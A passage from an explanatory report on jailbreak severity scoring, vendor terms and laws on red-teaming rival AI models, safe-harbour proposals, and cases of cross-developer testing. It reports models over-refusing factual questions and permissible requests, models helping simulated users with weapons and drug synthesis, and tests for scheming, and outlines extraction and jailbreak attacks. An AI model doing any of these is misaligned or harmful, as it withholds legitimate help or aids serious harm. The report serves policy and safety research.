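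The older rules sometimes work unchanged. Cattell and colleagues mention a Google team that found an attack on ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after the standard 90 days. Both companies could see what the flaw was, which made this case easier than most jailbreaks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

People who report software flaws can also use a common scale to rate their severity. Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks in early July 2026, when it put Fable 5 back on sale after the US government had forced it offline over a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the collaborators. Anthropic says the scale should let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since suspending a model over a jailbreak is harder to justify if an accepted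 scale rates the jailbreak as minor.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has five levels: none or informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, a grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
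| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that public tools don't already offer | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | The user needs a lot of skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
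| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or as good as public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak that is very hard to operate can still produce excellent attack code. Unreliable output lowers capability gain because the attacker needs hacking expertise of their own to pick out the few answers that work.

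If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and records CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the jailbreak is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A simple database attack of a kind common tutorials already teach gets CJS-0.

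The total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise if they think it understates the danger. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It may combine with other unrepaired jailbreaks into something worse. Or it may exploit a fundamental capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. By including this last reason, Anthropic acknowledges that not every jailbreak has the quick fix that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

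### One flaw at different dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging tool Log4j, which a great many Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Beraud (2024) recalls that it quickly became known as one of the most severe of the decade.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a capable model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found it at the time. The attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems that nobody was defending, so the capability gain would be large and the CJS level would be high.

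Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same code. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains no capability. The grading stops there and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing both times and only the other tools had changed.

This seems right as a measure of harm, but it makes things difficult for testers. A careful researcher who wants to prove that a jailbreak gets a model to search for flaws would naturally demonstrate it on an old, harmless flaw, and that demonstration would score zero on a strict reading of the scale. To earn a high score, the researcher would have to make the model find something new and dangerous. A sensible grader would consider what else the technique could find, but the draft doesn't make clear how much a grader may assume beyond what the tester has demonstrated.

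The days just after a flaw becomes public would also be hard to grade. Attackers know the flaw exists, but scanners may not detect it yet and many systems are still vulnerable. A model that finds the flaw and explains how to use it might still save an attacker time.

### Comparison with the score for software

The usual measure for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The US standards agency NIST gave Log4Shell a 10, and an unpatched server is as vulnerable to it now as in 2021. The zero on Anthropic's CJS scale is consistent with this because that scale rates how much a jailbroken model helps someone find or use a flaw, while CVSS rates the flaw itself.

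CVSS separates the flaw itself from changing circumstances. Its base metrics describe the flaw, its threat metrics account for whether attackers are using it, and its environmental metrics adjust the score for a particular organisation. The CJS scale has no fixed part like the base metrics, so a CJS level means very little without a date, and one from six months ago may be badly outdated.

The two systems also combine their components differently. According to the CVSS user guide, republished by CISO2CISO (2023), the designers of version 4.0 sorted some 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups, then used expert comparisons of the groups to rank them by severity. Anthropic's draft adds four numbers, so a low score on one axis partly offsets a high score on another. A middling CJS level could describe a severe technique that only one trusted person knows or a modest one that is widely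 available online, and these call for different responses.

Computer security ran into a similar problem, because a busy team can't tell from a severity score what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two other systems. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw soon, and SSVC leads to a decision, rather than a number, about how urgently to act. A developer could likewise publish the four CJS scores separately, which would give readers more information than the total does.

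### What the scale leaves out

The scale covers only cyber misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it but want similar scales for other catastrophic risks, which would need different axes. For biological weapons, there is no equivalent of a scanner to measure a capability gain against, and a grader can't safely test whether a model's instructions work.

It also has no axis for the number of companies affected. "Breadth" counts tasks, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model could get the same score as one that works on five companies' models. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, describes a rival score from 0 to 10 that does include the number of companies. A quarter of the score depends on the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects and 15% on the share of models, so a jailbreak that works on all of them gets four points for that. The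 rest depends on how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the output is. 0DIN's score isn't limited to cyber misuse, and it would be more useful to a coordinator deciding whom to warn. However, judging by its published formula, it doesn't account for what attackers can already do without the jailbreak.

Anthropic's scale does make that allowance, and somebody has to choose the baseline. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practice. That choice can decide a jailbreak's score. If the frontier models that FAR.AI broke cheaply count as tools that attackers already have, a jailbreak of a better-protected model may score zero whenever those models can do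 the same job, and the industry's worst safeguards would then set the standard for all the others.

A moving baseline also gives developers a reason to wait. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so if a developer ignores a serious jailbreak for long enough, the jailbreak's severity score may fall to zero without any repair. The lower score would accurately reflect the remaining risk, but not the months in which attackers could have used the jailbreak, so any record of how a developer responds should keep the original score.

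### Who does the grading?

On severity, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that developers grade reports about their own products, often by unpublished rules. A finding that one company puts in its top category may barely interest another. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at the companies, says that developers contest its severity ratings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

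Software vendors also argue for lower scores, and some rate their own flaws. But other people can usually obtain the software and check the scores, and a public body like NIST can publish its own. With a closed model, only the target developer has full access, and the evidence is gone after a repair.

A published scale helps with this, because a finder can apply the same four axes and say where the developer's scores look wrong without revealing the attack. The floor rule helps less than it seems to, because it stops a developer from lowering the total but not from choosing low scores to begin with. A low score for capability gain matters most, since a developer that sets it at zero never has to consider the other axes. Capability gain is probably also the hardest axis for an outsider to check, since it depends on what the model produced and what every other tool could have produced that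 day.

If developers tie rewards to the total score, the discoverability axis means that a finder who keeps quiet will earn less than one who posts the technique online. Developers could avoid this by basing rewards on the other three axes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let a finder appeal to an independent expert, who would grade the report by the published rules. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the override would appear in public statistics, so a company that kept downgrading its own flaws would become known for it. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to grade reports for every developer. Cattell and colleagues proposed their panel two years earlier for much the same reason: a vendor should not have the only say on a problem that only the vendor can verify.

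The industry has made more progress on a common scale than on an independent grader. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system that also covers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. A shared scale could stop a jailbreak from being rated critical at one company and trivial at the next. But the Forum's members are the companies whose safeguards people break, so someone else would still need to apply the scale.

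## Who is allowed to test a rival's model?

AI companies' terms bar almost everyone, including students and competitors' employees, from attacking a frontier model's safeguards without the developer's permission. Criminal law is less strict, at least in the US, but legislators wrote it to address break-ins, and how it applies to jailbreaks is uncertain. In practice, the target developer decides who may test its model and can reverse that decision.

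### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards", but allow "model evaluation and benchmarking". OpenAI defines none of these phrases, and they overlap. The policies clearly allow a rival to measure how well an OpenAI model writes code, and clearly bar it from hunting for a jailbreak. But a rival that sends the model 500 harmful requests in ordinary language and counts the refusals is running both a benchmark and a safety test that OpenAI didn't ask for.

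Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, without "prior authorization from Anthropic". Anthropic also runs programmes in which security professionals and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards. Approval lets them do more of their own work with the model, but is not permission to attack its safeguards.

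Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that helps people get around "abuse protections or safety filters". Google says it may make exceptions for scientific reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but the policy doesn't explain how to ask for one. Google's general terms also prohibit adversarial prompting outside its authorised testing programmes, according to ConductAtlas' record of them, *Prohibited Conduct and Abuse Policy*. In an archived copy, Google's rules for cloud customers bar them from testing the services to find "limitations or vulnerabilities" unless their agreement allows it.

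Researchers can have trouble finding out which rules apply. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They found Google's terms scattered across several documents, while DeepSeek, the only Chinese company in the comparison, had a short and loosely organised list of prohibited uses. All five companies banned abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails. They conclude that research on breaking guardrails would be prohibited, "red-teaming or not", even though the public needs it. The companies also want disputes settled near where they are based. DeepSeek's terms send disputes to Hangzhou and xAI's send them to Texas, so a university researcher in Britain could have to pursue a dispute abroad.

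Separate clauses deal with competition. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using the services "to build a competing product or service", reverse engineering them, or helping anyone else do either. These restrictions don't mention benchmarking. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using the service to develop competing models. OpenAI bans using its models or their outputs to train substitutes for them. By contrast, DeepSeek's terms in 2025 expressly let customers train other models on its outputs.

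These clauses restrict what a customer does with the service and don't ban anyone for working at a competitor. An engineer at a rival company who wants to attack Claude's safeguards needs Anthropic's authorisation under the same clause as a hobbyist. The competition clause becomes a problem only when the test results help to build something.

### The attacking model has terms too

Someone who uses one developer's model to attack another's has usually accepted both developers' terms. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing without specifying whose systems the ban covers. Read literally, the ban could stop a customer from using an OpenAI model to test another developer's model. Google's policy covers the security of other companies' services as well as Google's own.

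Anthropic forbids its customers to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". That clause is in a section about fraud and predatory practices, so Anthropic may have had swindlers in mind. A different section, on computer security, permits testing with the system owner's authorisation or under a bug bounty. But the permission applies only to that section. Someone who has Google's blessing to attack Gemini and uses Claude to do it could therefore still be in breach of Anthropic's policy. A sensible company wouldn't enforce it that way, but a careful lawyer would ask first. (With an open-weight attacking model there is a licence to read, but no account for anyone to close.)

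Developers may also face restrictions when they use a rival's model to improve their own defences. A natural way to make a model more resistant is to train it on attacks generated by another model. Under OpenAI's November rules, a competitor can't use OpenAI's models to prepare training data, write training tasks or score answers for a substitute model, unless its agreement says otherwise. The rule also applies to outputs first produced for an evaluation. Anthropic requires prior authorisation before a customer trains any AI model on Claude's outputs. A rival could therefore use either company's model to find weaknesses in its own safeguards, but might need permission to use the same conversations to fix them.

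### What a breach costs

The most likely penalty is loss of access. Anthropic says that if it suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, suspend or end the service. It can suspend a business customer's account without a prior hearing if it reasonably believes somebody has broken the usage policy, and it can end the contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI lets customers appeal enforcement decisions and says it will try to correct mistakes.

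A lawsuit is possible but has obstacles. Anthropic's commercial terms require 45 days of informal talks and then private arbitration, in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin, though either side can still go to court for an order to stop the conduct. The terms exclude lost profits and generally cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, which may be a few hundred dollars for a small research account. But if a third party sues Anthropic over a customer's forbidden use, the customer has to cover the claim, and the cap doesn't apply.

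The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement is harsher on this point. It lets the company claim indirect losses, including lost profits, from a customer who bypasses its safety measures. The agreement normally limits the total to a year's fees, but not in cases of wilful misconduct. Because jailbreaking is deliberate, OpenAI could at least argue that the limit doesn't apply.

A ban may end an independent researcher's project halfway through, and Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through a new account. A large company can absorb most legal costs, but its staff may depend on the rival's product for their daily work, as OpenAI's did.

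### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

On 1 August 2025, news broke that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude through its API, the connection that lets a customer's software use a model directly. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. Its staff compared Claude with OpenAI's own models at coding and creative writing. They also checked how Claude responded to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, and used the results to adjust their own models.

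Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* connects this to the clauses against reverse engineering and building competing products. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was "industry standard". She called the decision to block OpenAI disappointing because OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic.

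Nulty also said that Anthropic would keep giving OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", which he too called standard practice across the industry. The two companies' public agreement, during a dispute, that a competitor may test a model for safety is useful evidence of a norm. But neither company presented this access as a right, and Anthropic could decide which of OpenAI's requests counted as benchmarking or safety testing.

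The distinction is also hard to apply. When OpenAI tested Claude on self-harm prompts and then adjusted its own models, it was both evaluating safety and using what it learned to improve a competing product. If that use breaches Anthropic's commercial terms, a rival can run safety tests only if it ignores the results. Under a more workable reading, the terms would forbid testing for the purpose of copying the product or its abilities, but companies could still learn from each other's safety failures. The terms don't state either reading.

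### Why rivals' traffic looks suspicious

Developers have become more worried about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason for its new restrictions, but it also gives a safety reason, which is that a model trained on its outputs can acquire its models' abilities without their safeguards.

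Distillation and automated red-teaming can look much alike to the developer whose model is being queried. In both, software sends a large number of systematically varied requests and saves the answers. A tester may also look for ways to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, which OpenAI now forbids because that reasoning is valuable training material. The developer can see the requests but not how the answers are used. If the account belongs to a competitor, the developer has good reason to assume the answers will be used to train a competing model.

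The contracts make it difficult for a rival to avoid suspicion by hiding its identity. Anthropic prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection and reselling access to Claude through unauthorised services. Its business customers must cooperate when it asks them to verify who they are and what they are doing. OpenAI requires its approval for any intermediary that gives third parties direct access to its models. These rules are reasonable protection against copying, but they also make it hard for a tester to check what an ordinary anonymous customer would get. A developer that knows which account is the tester's could, in principle, give it stronger safeguards than everyone else's.

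Because developers are hostile to copying, an honest rival has more reason to test openly. If its staff register as testers and say in advance how much traffic to expect, the developer has less reason to mistake their work for a distillation campaign. However, they have to ask permission and can't test by surprise.

### American law

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. A company that suffers enough loss can also sue under it. For years lawyers worried that breaking a website's terms of service might violate the law. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), after a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers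 entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not using permitted parts for a bad reason.

A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot resembles that officer more than a burglar, because they have an account and type into the box provided. A prosecutor could reply that a classifier is a kind of gate and the jailbreaker got through it. The Court also left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. The legal risk rises sharply after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. A rival's testers would be in a similar position if they kept testing through new accounts after a formal warning.

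In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to make the class of devices or services they accessed, or its users, safer.

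The policy offers limited protection. It guides federal prosecutors but gives a defendant no rights in court, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. It refers to security flaws, and many jailbreaks don't fit the usual definition of one. The word "solely" is a problem for competitors, because an engineer whose employer hopes to win customers from the target has more than one purpose, however careful the test. The part about using the findings is easier for competitors to meet, since a company that repairs its own chatbot after breaking a rival's has made the same class of services safer.

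Copyright law adds a second prohibition. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian turned them down in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office.

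The exemption was refused because the Copyright Office wasn't persuaded that section 1201 was holding the researchers back. Most of the obstacles they described, such as account bans and restrictive contract terms, came from companies' control over their own services, and an exemption from copyright law would not have removed them. The refusal left researchers without the certainty they wanted, but it was not a ruling that jailbreaking is illegal. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

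### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access to programs or data an offence, with no defence for people who do it to improve security. British security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for researchers who find and report flaws within certain limits. A defence written for ordinary software might not cover jailbreaks.

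The EU has gone further for AI. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model before release, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

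The code also gives these evaluators something close to a safe harbour. Signatories may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

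This is stronger than anything in the American policy, because it covers bans as well as lawsuits and limits how long the developer can keep a finding quiet. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the evaluators and, although it must publish its criteria, can write them to exclude competitors. Anyone who starts testing without being accepted gets no protection from this part of the code.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European technical standard from late 2025, requires organisations to publish a policy for receiving reports of AI vulnerabilities and encourages them to use independent testers, according to Woolslayer in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. The standard isn't law, but he expects it to influence regulators, auditors and buyers. Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, which sells testing and disclosure services and so gains if companies take the standard seriously. A policy for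 receiving reports doesn't by itself give researchers permission to look for vulnerabilities.

### The case for a safe harbour

If contracts are the main obstacle, the companies that wrote them can remove it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked developers to make two promises: a legal one not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure, and a technical one not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, because protection from lawsuits doesn't let them keep testing if their accounts are suspended.

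Longpre and his colleagues argued that a ban on testing, like legal threats against people who find software flaws, mostly deters those who would have reported what they found. Some developers run access programmes for researchers, but this lets the company choose its own critics. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could decide who qualifies, and that people who lose their accounts should have a proper way to appeal. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group that Longpre also led, tied protection for researchers to disclosure programmes with standard reports and rules of engagement.

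A later project, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for the promise. It surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three accept anonymous reports. Someone who breaks the terms to find a jailbreak must therefore usually give their name to report it, so their safest choice is to say nothing.

Davidson and colleagues propose a similar remedy. They want policymakers and research institutions to press for a standard "Research Use" addendum to the companies' terms, modelled on academic licences for software and data. It would permit genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight. This would suit a university with an ethics board, but it would suit Barton-Cooper and Gleave's independent jailbreakers less well and a company's security team hardly at all.

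HackerOne introduced its safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, as standard text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive terms that would forbid it. The text is meant for behaviour that older safe harbours, written for software flaws, may not clearly cover. It applies only to the adopting company's own AI systems, because a company can't waive somebody else's rights. A researcher who uses one company's model to attack another's would therefore need both companies to adopt it.

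The main objection is that a malicious user, once caught, could claim to be doing research. A developer that sees someone extracting instructions for a nerve agent shouldn't have to wait to find out whether they mean well. This is a good reason for researchers to register in advance and avoid the most dangerous outputs, and for developers to be able to pause an account while they check. It is a weaker reason to refuse the legal promise, because a developer can withhold it from people who turn out to have acted in bad faith.

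### Should it cover a competitor's staff?

The people who proposed these safe harbours were mostly thinking of academics, journalists and independent researchers. A competitor's employees may need one less. They are less vulnerable, because their employer has lawyers and can ask the target developer for permission. Their employer also has something to offer in return, since each company may want to test the other's models. Wong's remark that OpenAI's API was still open to Anthropic was a reminder of that.

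Competitors are riskier customers for the target than academics are. An academic who collects 10,000 of a model's answers will probably write a paper, while a competitor could train on them. If a safe harbour stopped developers from banning anyone who claimed to be testing, distillers could avoid bans by making that claim. Competitors might also use a finding to create bad publicity, as Epic accused Google of doing.

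Computer security has mostly judged researchers by what they do rather than by who employs them. Vendors who distrust the motives of Google's Project Zero still fix the flaws it reports. A jailbreak that helps with a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether a rival or an independent researcher finds it. If the rules protect independent researchers who report jailbreaks but not rivals who do the same, a rival's lawyers may tell its engineers to keep quiet about what they find, or to save it for sales meetings.

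Competitors would also be hard to define. Large technology companies sell their own models, rent computers to other developers and build products on other developers' models, so one company can be another's rival, supplier and customer at once. Independent testers take contracts from several developers. If a safe harbour excluded competitors, a company could pay an outside firm to do the same test, and the public would know less about who had wanted it done. Requiring every tester to disclose its funders would address the conflict of interest more directly.

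Hacking laws apply to individuals, so an engineer who tests a rival's model on a manager's instructions could face a complaint in their own name. A company can survive a lawsuit, but the argument that competitors can look after themselves doesn't extend to their staff.

The legal promise should cover a competitor's staff on the same terms as anybody else, because the reasons for it depend on how testers test and report. The technical promise should carry more conditions when the tester could profit from the answers. A target developer could reasonably ask a rival to use a declared account with an agreed volume of traffic, and to promise not to train on the outputs or use them in its products. The developer could not check that promise from its own logs, so it would need either an outside auditor with access to the rival's records or a good deal of trust in the rival.

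## How have rival developers tested each other so far?

Developers were testing each other's models before Longpre and his colleagues proposed a safe harbour. At first, one company tested the others' models and told them afterwards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other, and the largest American developers signed an agreement to share what they learn about attacks.

### Testing first, telling the target afterwards

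In July 2023, researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely while they were working on an unrelated paper. By the end of the month they realised that it was reproducing passages from its training data, some of which contained real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200 and described the work in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023).

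Cattell and colleagues cite an attack on ChatGPT. The researchers who found it sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, the same period that Google's Project Zero gives software vendors. As far as they knew, the attack worked on no other commercial model. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied. Several other people had noticed the same odd behaviour in early August, and at least one posted about it publicly, though they didn't realise that the text ChatGPT produced was training data.

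OpenAI's known changes were narrow. According to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, OpenAI was filtering some of the requests by the time the paper appeared. 404 Media found that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as violations of its terms. The researchers had explained in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post about the work, that this would not be enough because the model still contains memorized training data.

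Several of the same people asked permission before their next study. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied a small part of the weights of commercial models through their public services. Doing this to two of OpenAI's smaller models cost less than $20. The attack also worked on Google's PaLM-2, so the Google researchers were exposing a weakness in their employer's model as well as a competitor's.

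In December 2023, the researchers warned every service they knew to be vulnerable and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. OpenAI approved the extraction of its weights in advance and helped confirm the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. One of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. According to the team's blog post about the paper, Google restricted its service after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out that month. The researchers agreed not to publish the size of one of the models behind ChatGPT.

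Neither study tried to get dangerous instructions out of a model, which made both easier to publish. The first would probably break OpenAI's terms today, because they ban unsolicited safety testing even by people who report what they find.

In 2024, Microsoft warned other AI vendors about two jailbreaks. The first, which Microsoft found and named Crescendo, worked against the best-known language models, and Microsoft quickly sent the vendors the technical details so that they could check their own systems. It tested the second, Skeleton Key, in April and May. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* lists the targets as models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) reports that Microsoft told the affected vendors before it published in June.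 They had less than three months' notice, and perhaps only a few weeks.

Microsoft added protection against Skeleton Key to the models it manages in its Azure cloud and updated its own AI products. Unusually, it rents out other developers' models as well as competing with them, so it could protect its customers without waiting for those developers to act. There seems to be no comparable public account of what the other six companies changed.

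Anthropic gave a similar warning in April 2024, when it published a jailbreak that worked on its own models and on several competitors'. It said it had already described the technique in confidence to researchers at universities and rival companies. It had also added some protections to its own products.

When a jailbreak works on every developer's models, the company that finds it can fix its own before warning the others. No one has coordinated these warnings the way CERT/CC does for shared software flaws, so each company has decided for itself when to warn the others.

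### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models by agreement. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do the same. Both companies published their findings on 27 August.

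Each company relaxed some of the safeguards that run outside the model. OpenAI says this is common practice when testing for dangerous abilities, since those safeguards would interfere with the tests. The exchange therefore measured how the models had learned to behave, not how hard it would have been for an ordinary customer to break the finished product. OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude through a public API.

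#### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested whether the models put a developer's instructions above a user's, how well they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed, meaning they lied or worked against the people they were meant to serve.

The main jailbreak test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for roughly 1,200 attempts. An automatic grader scored each answer, and OpenAI compared the models on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. All four reasoning models held up well, although each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read through the errors and concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. It tended to mark polite, nuanced refusals as failures, and Claude gave more of those.

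In a second test, the model had to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer, no matter how the student argued. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin, which OpenAI called surprising. When OpenAI put the rules in a developer message, a channel Claude does not have, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret.

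The two companies' models differed most in how often they refused. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more invented ones. Sonnet 4 declined a third of the history questions and 81% of the music questions. Most of these refusals happened because the model was uncertain, not because the question was dangerous, so they don't measure how well a safeguard works.

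#### What Anthropic found

In its side of the exchange, Anthropic used its own AI to probe another developer's models. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another Claude-based investigator ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's staff also wrote fictional scenarios by hand.

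GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Often a direct request was enough. Opus 4 resisted more than those three but sometimes helped, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Anthropic also tested whether models refused requests they should have accepted. In extreme cases, o3 refused about 4% of these requests and Sonnet 4 refused less than 1%.

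The results for o4-mini are the best argument for the exercise. The model looked nearly as strong as o3 on OpenAI's own jailbreak test, but it was willing to help with serious misuse in Anthropic's longer conversations. These results are compatible because the two tests used different requests and methods. A developer that relied on OpenAI's test would have been too confident in the model.

Both companies also published results that favoured the other, which a company seeking only good publicity could have left out. OpenAI reported that Claude was best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* also noted.

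#### What the companies said about the limits

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a like-for-like ranking. It had developed many of the attacks against its own models before replaying them on Claude. An attack built for one model may miss another's weak points, so Claude may have looked stronger on those tests than it was. OpenAI also said that its access to the models and familiarity with them differed, and that its tests deliberately stressed the models and do not represent ordinary use.

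The flaws in Anthropic's tests mostly risked favouring its own models. It used Claude to summarise and score much of the material, and Claude might judge its own style more kindly. It connected the models to some tests in a way that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have handicapped the reasoning models. Some tests relied on a feature that OpenAI does not offer outsiders. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team can explore all the useful ways to design such tests, which is a good reason for developers to swap them.

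The timing limited what customers could learn. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 20 days before the findings came out, so the results for OpenAI's models covered ones it had already begun to replace. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-5 is better on several of the weaknesses Anthropic found, but the exchange did not test that claim. In the same month, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. Both companies said this was unrelated to the exchange, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

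OpenAI called the exchange a pilot and wrote that further rounds would be easier with standard testing tools. As of early December 2026, the two companies do not appear to have published a second round or brought in a third developer. Testing software has spread, however. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source auditing tool listed on its *Alignment Science Blog*, in which AI agents build test situations for other models. A developer can run such a tool on a competitor's model without arranging an exchange, if the competitor's terms allow it.

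### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

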